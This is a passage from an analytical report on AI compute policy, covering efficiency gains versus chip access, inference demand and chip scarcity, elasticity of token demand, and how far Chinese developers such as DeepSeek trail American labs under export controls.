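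The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. Over the whole period, shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which is small compared with the 5,000-fold difference in compute between the two models.

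The results are very different at a low, fixed score. The compute that major developers needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure probably overstates the access effect because its endpoint is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model, and the count appears to leave out the compute used to train that larger model.

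The finding about the frontier has weaknesses too. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates of the compute behind several large commercial models, though compute still dominated when they dropped those models. They also left out reasoning models. When they added ten, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

### Ceilings, and faster imitation

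Extra chips lose their value on a task that has a best possible result. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth building. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. The leader's performance stops rising at the ceiling, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. If the ceiling in the example is 200 units, the larger rival reaches it after one threefold gain and the smaller after three. Once both have reached it, the larger rival's extra chips make no difference to that task.

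Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that AI in general may behave like this. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Because a model's loss falls towards a floor as compute grows, the difference between the two is

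loss gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − A × (14^t × C₀)^−0.155

where t is the number of years, C₀ is the compute that both start with, and A is a constant. Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens for a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

Their real-world evidence is mixed. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the best have moved closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also concede that tiny differences in loss could decide a contest between adversaries.

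*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap eventually closes, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. One skill can often be measured in both ways. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so more compute adds nothing if the goal is only to beat humans, but the stronger of two chess programs still tends to win. Similarly, a model's success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the length of task it can complete has no obvious limit. In the paper's illustrative projection, a developer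 with a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at about 55 per cent of the leader's speed. It catches up on one-hour tasks but falls further behind on task length.

A score near its ceiling can understate gains in reliability. Tucker and colleagues point out that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, which looks like a small improvement, raises the expected number of tasks before the first error from 99 to 999. But adding compute reduces errors slowly. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. By the same formula, the larger rival in the example, with 4.9 times the compute, would make only about a fifth fewer errors than the smaller one. That could be a minor convenience or a decisive advantage, depending on the use.

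The smaller rival can also close the gap by adopting improvements faster, for instance through distillation. If its efficiency rises sixfold each year while the larger rival's triples, the ratio halves every year and reaches one after about 2.3 years. It probably could not overtake the larger rival this way, because it would have nothing left to copy. A state may not need to train a model at all if a leading developer publishes the model's parameters or spies steal them. It would then need chips only to run the model.

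### Contests, secrets and automated research

More compute stays valuable when the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of opposing lawyers and of financial trading, where a tiny speed advantage can be worth a lot. If both sides' models improve equally, the stronger one still wins, and the chips behind its lead are worth as much as before. Fogelson and colleagues add that this can hold even when both sides are approaching the same performance ceiling, because at any moment the side with more compute is slightly closer to it. Some military competition probably works this way, for example between drones and air defences.

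Leaders can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the larger rival in the example keeps a threefold gain secret, the ratio rises from 4.9 to 14.8, and the smaller rival stays below the 40-unit threshold. Secrecy delays the spread of capabilities, but in the analysis by Fogelson and colleagues, it does not prevent rivals from converging when performance is measured on a scale with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

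Up to early 2025, developers' secret methods seem to have mattered much less at the frontier than chips. In Mertens and colleagues' breakdown of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, extra compute contributed almost ten times as much as the developers' own methods. Those methods made more difference to small models, where some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance.

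A larger stock of chips might become more valuable if AI systems take over AI research. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could run more of these automated researchers and might find improvements in algorithms and hardware sooner. Better algorithms may also be of limited use without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but only until that quality reaches the same number as compute. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Capability therefore cannot exceed the square of compute, which would be 5,476 for a state with 74 units of compute and 225 for one with 15. If both states reached that limit, a 4.9-fold lead in compute would become a 24-fold lead in capability.

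The same paper suggests a reason the past may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because their own runs kept growing. If so, researchers in a state with few chips might look for, and find, methods that work well in small runs.

### Denying the frontier and denying a capability

*Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) concludes that whether efficiency could defeat American export controls depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter. A government may want its rival to stay behind or never to have a particular capability, and better algorithms affect these two aims very differently.

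An efficiency gain that everyone shares does little harm to a government's aim of staying ahead, because the ratio of its effective compute to its rivals' stays the same. A gain that favours large training runs increases that ratio. The government still has to maintain its lead in chips, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that no country is likely to dominate AI for long without better access to compute than its rivals. Imitation threatens this aim more than efficiency does, because it helps only the side that is behind.

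If the aim is to keep a rival from a capability that needs a fixed amount of effective compute, controlling chips delays the rival. The smaller rival in the example needs 2.7 times its current effective compute to reach the 40-unit threshold. If efficiency triples every year, it gets there in about 11 months with no new chips. Taking away half of its chips would delay it by another seven and a half months, whatever the threshold. To keep the rival below the threshold permanently, the government would have to take away two thirds of its remaining chips every year. Fogelson and colleagues likewise distinguish between cases where performance has a limit, in which controls on compute delay a rival, and cases where it has none, in which they can preserve a lasting gap.

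Hampton used the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order on AI as a rough marker of dangerous capability, and judged that better algorithms alone might bring China to the equivalent of that threshold within a few years.

Some biological capabilities probably become dangerous at a fixed level, however good the best models are. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for pathogens that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. Reaching that level may also take little computing power. They note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Control over advanced chips would hardly slow a state that needed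 only a specialised model trained with that much computing power.

Cyberattacks are different because defenders can respond. If a stronger model has already found and fixed the flaws in a piece of software, a weaker one will find fewer to exploit. Attackers therefore need more compute as the strongest models improve, and the larger rival's lead keeps its value as long as it uses its models for defence and people install the fixes. The number of targets an attacker can handle at once also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, with no upper limit.

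The value of a delay depends on what a government does with it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others. They suggest requiring leading developers to share what they learn about the risks, building defensive tools with the best models, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Faster efficiency gains leave less time for these measures, so a government that relies on chip controls to keep a capability from others has to prepare sooner.

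## Does running models keep chips scarce even if training gets cheap?

A state that can train a strong model with fewer chips still needs chips to run it, and it needs more as more people and machines use the model. Total demand for chips could therefore stay as high as before, or rise, if the added use takes at least as many chips as more efficient training saves.

### Tasks, tokens and chip time

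The compute that inference needs is the product of three quantities:

inference compute = number of tasks × tokens per task × chip time per token

Better algorithms and chips mainly reduce chip time per token, but tokens per task have risen steeply since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

To answer a request, a model first reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results in the chip's high-bandwidth memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes these two stages for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The speed of calculation limits the reading stage, while the speed of moving data limits the writing stage.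 Because each fetch of the parameters serves all users of a rack, the rack's output rises with each extra user up to about 870 at once. Software can also raise total output by 1.6 to 2 times with no new chips through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together.

Long inputs reduce output sharply. Epoch AI estimated the output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, using a calculation it had corrected against 111 real test runs. The chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Output falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000, so an input 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold.

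Reasoning models use more tokens per task, and agents, which are models that work through a job by themselves with tools such as a code editor, use even more. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, an agent makes 20 to 100 exchanges with the model per task. The model usually needs the record of earlier steps at each new one, so an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps sends the model about 1.5 million tokens. Operators avoid reprocessing most of this by storing the earlier results, but the stored results fill the chip's memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations can force operators to move the data to slower memory.

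Agents use more tokens per task than chatbots do, and more chip time per token because their inputs are long. They probably also increase the number of tasks, since they can do work that chatbots could not.

### Why the best models stay expensive to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark result falls. They collected the per-token prices that companies charged between April 2024 and October 2025 from archived pages of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, then multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, which Epoch AI records. This counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, which a comparison of per-token prices would miss. Their largest sample, for the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for the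 programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, had only 21 prices for 19 models.

Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. The estimate for programming was 4.7-fold, but the data are so sparse that prices may not have fallen at all. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

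Lower prices can reflect thinner profit margins or cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues separately analyzed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many companies compete to run them and margins are probably thin. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. That figure depends on counting only the best-value models. When they included every open-weight model, the adjusted price on the science questions did not clearly fall.

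Over the same period, the average cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on the programming test. Newer models are larger and reason for longer, so the savings went into better answers.

Paying customers behave similarly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price of a model of fixed quality fell by 71 per cent a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent, because they used most of the savings to move to better models.

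### How developers divide their compute

At OpenAI, the developer with the best public figures, inference has grown to use about as much compute as research and training. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, and about $5 billion on research and training, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. By 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though another Epoch AI analysis puts inference nearer 40 per cent.

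Most of the computing power used for research and training goes to experiments. Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, used only a small part of it at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. If a developer uses 50 per cent of its chips for inference, 40 per cent for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, an algorithm that makes final runs three times as efficient frees less than 7 per cent of its chips. If the algorithm also makes experiments three times as efficient, it frees a third of the chips, provided that researchers do not use the savings to run more experiments. Savings are largest if the algorithm also produces a smaller model that is just as good, since inference then needs fewer chips too.

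AI research also increasingly relies on inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. A laboratory that uses agents to run its experiments needs chips for both the agents and the experiments.

OpenAI is not typical of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. No one has published a reliable split between training and running models for the rest.

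### Token volumes and the supply of chips

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second in spring 2026, and the research group Exponential View estimated the world total at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year, so a shortage is likely if both trends continue.

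This comparison is weaker than it looks because the token counts mix large and small models, in proportions nobody outside the companies knows. Epoch AI found that the GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have run a trillion-parameter model for all of the world's tokens, as long as the inputs were short or of medium length. Agents are harder to serve. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The same chips could supply 500 million a second at the longest inputs.

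Rental prices give more direct evidence of scarcity. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and capacity available without a long contract sold out, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's coding agent and for open-weight models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital. That spending may have as much to do with training as with inference. Amazon's price for H100s reserved in advance then rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Chips usually lose value once their successors are on sale, so a rising price for a chip two generations old is a strong sign of shortage.

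Supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on AI chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year after inflation (2.5 divided by 1.5).

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as computing power, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Even the larger figure is less than the growth in tokens.

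New capacity is slow to arrive because a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

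Demand for AI chips strains some parts of the supply chain more than others. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic fabrication, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers could therefore move factory capacity from phones to AI chips more easily than they could find more memory. Because the speed at which chips generate tokens depends on how fast they can access their memory, growth in inference adds most to the importance of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

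### Jevons's argument as a test

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption because they made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. Technology executives and investors often apply his argument to AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing tokens, treats the argument as a serious objection to its proposal, because a tax would hold back the uses that cheaper AI makes possible.

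The price elasticity of demand turns the argument into something that researchers can test. Suppose that a new algorithm lets each chip do g times as much work, chip prices stay the same and sellers pass on the whole saving. The price of the work then falls to 1/g of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity e, buyers want g^e times as much work. Each chip does g times as much, so the number of chips they need changes by a factor of

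g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

Chip demand therefore rises only if the elasticity is above one. In the short run, though, the number of chips is fixed, so a change in demand changes the rent per chip instead. Rents adjust until buyers want exactly as many chips as exist, which by the same reasoning multiplies them by g^((e − 1)/e). The table shows the changes in chip demand and rent for a threefold gain in efficiency.

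| Elasticity | Work done, if chip supply can adjust | Chips needed, if supply can adjust | Rent per chip, if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.58 times | 0.33 times |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 0.72 times | 0.62 times |
| 1.0 | 3 times | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers use 70 per cent more tokens on about 40 per cent fewer chips. Rapid growth in token use therefore doesn't by itself confirm Jevons's argument.

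Demand can also grow for reasons other than price. When a model learns to do something no earlier model could, people want more of its work at any given price. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a threefold efficiency gain each year, chip demand would still rise if growth unrelated to price exceeded 1.7-fold a year. Chips would then stay scarce, even though efficiency gains alone would make them less scarce.

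### How good are the measured elasticities?

A crude estimate of the price elasticity of demand compares growth in use with the fall in price. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year, while the price of a fixed level of model quality fell 3.4-fold a year. If lower prices caused all the growth, the elasticity would be almost 3. But OpenRouter was also gaining customers, and models were becoming able to do new work. Developers' revenue is hard to interpret for the same reason. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Either an elasticity above one or a better product would make spending rise as prices fall.

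More careful studies find elasticities near one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used the fact that several companies often run the same open-weight model and change their prices on different days. When a company cut its price, the number of tokens it sold rose by a slightly larger percentage. Some of those tokens presumably came from competitors running the same model, which adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity of the whole market would be lower than the measured one. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for Jevons's effect in the short run. They call their estimates preliminary and say they could not fully rule out that prices respond to demand.

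Zhang and colleagues compared different models and found a price elasticity of about 0.7, but they give good reasons to distrust it. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are, and neither method they tried for correcting this worked. They also point out that a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, so the figure does not fit with how profitable companies set prices. Even if the figure is right, it measures how buyers divide the market among models, not how large the market becomes.

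Neither of two descriptive studies of OpenRouter data found highly elastic demand overall. whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found an elasticity of almost exactly one, and that price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in a model's volume. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, describes demand as inelastic overall but found that some very cheap, fast models had attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose. Writers who expect a high elasticity tend to assume it. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), for instance, predicts that demand for inference will be elastic because cheaper computation makes new uses worthwhile, but does not measure the elasticity.

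All these measurements come from the same marketplace, where customers can change models by editing one line of code. They leave out most large corporate contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. They also cover reactions over only days or weeks, whereas a company may need a year to build a product around a cheaper model. Elasticity is probably higher in the long run, as it is for most goods, but nobody has shown that it is above one, so the claim that efficiency itself increases demand for chips is unproven. There is much better evidence that demand, whatever the causes, has so far grown faster than efficiency.

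### Could older and smaller chips do the work?

Total demand for inference could stay high while the most advanced chips become less important, because much of the work does not need the best models. Demirer and colleagues scored the models in use on a scale where the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7. The median token came from a model scoring 0.44, and the 90th percentile was about 0.6.

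Some uses may already be saturated, meaning users gain little from a better model. In programming, a leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of the tokens in nine weeks as buyers move to newer ones. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation Zhang and colleagues found no decline. A translation service that is satisfied with its current model will use later efficiency gains to cut costs, and will need fewer chips unless it translates much more text. But programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so the saturated uses that Zhang and colleagues observed account for little of the total.

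Efficient models could make the chip supply go much further. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. Thirty-three million is about one agent for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. A government that wants AI throughout its economy therefore faces a severe shortage if it insists on the best models, though the shortage may disappear if it accepts models that are good enough.

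Laptops and phones could take over some of the work of running models. Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, far more than these devices have. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. The device's owner has already paid for the chip, which does not need high-bandwidth memory or the packaging that goes with it. However, a device serves one user, so it cannot use each fetch of the parameters for hundreds of people, as a data centre does. It is also poorly suited to agents with long inputs. And the newest phone and laptop processors come from the same few leading-edge factories as AI chips, so moving inference to devices would ease the shortage of memory and packaging more than it would reduce a state's dependence on Taiwan for fabrication.

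Older data-centre chips are a more immediate substitute. Frontier training links huge numbers of chips to work on one model, but inference requests from different users are independent, and a single rack can serve hundreds of people. An operator can therefore spread inference over many sites and several generations of chip. Digital Citizen reports that rents for the A100, the H100's predecessor, have also been rising, which suggests buyers still find it useful.

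A state that cannot buy the newest processors could thus run everyday services on larger numbers of older or domestically made ones, if it has the electricity and can make enough of them. It would struggle to match the scale of data centres that use the newest processors. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Running agents this way is harder still because they need so much fast memory. A government that wants to limit a rival's use of agents may therefore gain more from controlling high-bandwidth memory than from controlling the most advanced processors.

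## Could Chinese developers do without the restricted chips?

China offers the fullest test of whether efficiency can replace chips. American export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy since 2022, yet those companies keep releasing models only months behind the best American ones. More efficient algorithms are one explanation. Chinese developers may also have relied on chips they bought before the rules tightened, on smuggled or rented chips, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, or on the outputs of American models. The explanation matters to a state that controls chip supply because stockpiles age and governments can try to stop smuggling, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.

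### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2,788,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time: 2,664,000 for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days.

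DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out staff, data, buildings and the chips themselves, which cost far more to buy than to rent for two months. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects estimates of the company's hardware. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If that is right, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of those chips, and the servers cost nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure.

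DeepSeek acquired its most important chips before American export controls covered them. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then made the H800, which kept the processing power but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it legally in China for about a year, until Washington restricted it too. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, if the rules had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have needed the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

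V3 is weak evidence that Chinese developers could do without restricted chips, because DeepSeek trained it on a few thousand chips that were nearly as good as the best available and that Washington later restricted.

### Where the savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for each token. This saves computation only if the work is spread evenly across groups of parameters ("experts"), because otherwise a few do everything while the rest go unused. Developers usually enforce balance with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead made each expert slightly less likely to be chosen when it was overloaded and slightly more likely when it was underused.

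DeepSeek also got more work out of each chip by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the commonly used 16-bit numbers. It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, which hid most of the delay from the H800's slower connections. The analyst Ben Thompson took these choices as a sign that DeepSeek really had used H800s, since they make most sense on chips with slow connections. DeepSeek also used latent attention, which compresses the intermediate results that a chip stores while generating an answer, so each chip can serve more users.

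The savings were real, and Allen reports that American researchers reproduced some of the results. But Allen judges that the savings continued an existing trend, and that American companies had already discovered some of the methods without publishing them. DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, so companies with much larger clusters could adopt them.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

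*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers with unlimited chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek had to. On this view, China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both plentiful compute and the best algorithms. The commentary noted that its conclusion depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

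Heim and Huang replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the controls had hardly begun to work. Chinese companies were still running data centres full of chips they had bought earlier, and the controls would be tested when those chips needed replacing. They also expected controls to do more harm to a whole industry than to a single training run, because AI companies typically used 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve models. And DeepSeek may have needed many chips to develop its efficient methods, since finding them takes a lot of trial and error.

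Lin and Heim added that if having less compute produced better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field, and they do not. Allen also argued against the Brookings reading that nobody knows how far ahead China would be without controls, and that because Nvidia could sell every chip it made, each chip China did not get went to another customer, usually an American one. These critics are not fully independent of each other, because Heim co-wrote two of the pieces and the paper by Pilz and colleagues that set out the access and performance effects.

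All three defences of the controls cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Liang also said that Chinese developers needed four times the compute to match the best foreign results. Heim and Huang treat this fourfold gap as a measure of the chip shortage, and Allen treats it as the penalty for using H800s. However, Liang attributed half of the gap to data efficiency, because Chinese developers needed twice as much training data for the same result. That is a weakness of method, and it suggests that Chinese developers were then less efficient than the American leaders, despite being shorter of chips.

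The argument resurfaced in April 2026 in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, which called it outdated to see chips as a permanent chokepoint. It gave three reasons: smuggling weakens the controls, developers now gain a lot from better algorithms, and the benefits of AI depend on how widely a society uses it. The third is also a reason chips still matter, because wide use requires many of them for inference. The second relies on DeepSeek, whose early successes came from Nvidia hardware, so later Chinese models are a better test.

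### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between Chinese and American models has been fairly steady when measured in time. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek released its next major version, V4, in April 2026, 16 months after V3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed it about eight months behind. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4, performed on cybersecurity tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

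Measured in percentages, the gap between US and Chinese AI shrank to 6 per cent or less. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports a Stanford estimate of 2.7 per cent in March 2026, down from over 30 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October.

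These percentages probably understate the difference, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. V4 scored 90 per cent on a public science benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's own private programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about two months behind. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing any results.

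The same problem arose with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and on the headline benchmarks it looked level with models only days or weeks older. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

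By December the gap looked wide again. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, according to Qi's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). Artificial Analysis had changed its index in late October, adding harder software and research tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version, so much of the drop comes from the change in the index, though Qi, who runs an AI company, thinks the new version is closer to the work that people now want from AI.

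A lag can become a greater handicap even if it stays the same length. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model seven months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long as the leader can.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026. He Yingchen (何映辰, 2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China had about 10 per cent by performance but 18 per cent by number of chips, because it relies on weaker ones. Other estimates put the American share closer to 74 per cent and the Chinese share closer to 15 per cent. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records,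 because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Such records are a poor guide to chips made and packaged in China, and they would count a smuggled chip under the country it passed through.

These shares make it possible to check whether the seven-month lag needs any special explanation. Suppose that both countries have equally good algorithms and that their largest training runs differ in proportion to their national compute. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rate worked out earlier from the fivefold and threefold trends, the follower matches what the leader could do t years ago, where

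t = log(compute ratio) / log(15)

A ratio of 4.9 (74 to 15) gives a lag of seven months, and a ratio of 7.2 (72 to 10) gives nearly nine. The measured gap is thus about what the difference in chips would produce if Chinese developers were no more efficient than American ones.

The assumption about training runs is the weak point. If the largest Chinese runs were 20 times smaller than the largest American ones, the same formula would predict a lag of 13 months, and something else would have to explain the other six. Chinese compute does seem more scattered, since only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

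Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to keep up, so national totals are the wrong measure. He projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, but judged that China could already assemble clusters of 100,000, the size of the largest American training runs when he wrote. He expects improvised clusters to fall short by 2030, when a frontier model might need millions of chips.

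### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

Almost 60 per cent of the chips in Harithas's projection for China were Nvidia products designed to comply with American export rules: 790,000 A800s and H800s bought before October 2023, and 1.9 million H20s and B20s. Kumar and Sahu cite several sources who believe that DeepSeek was still using H800s years later, when it trained V4 on a mixture of H800s and Huawei chips, although the details remain disputed.

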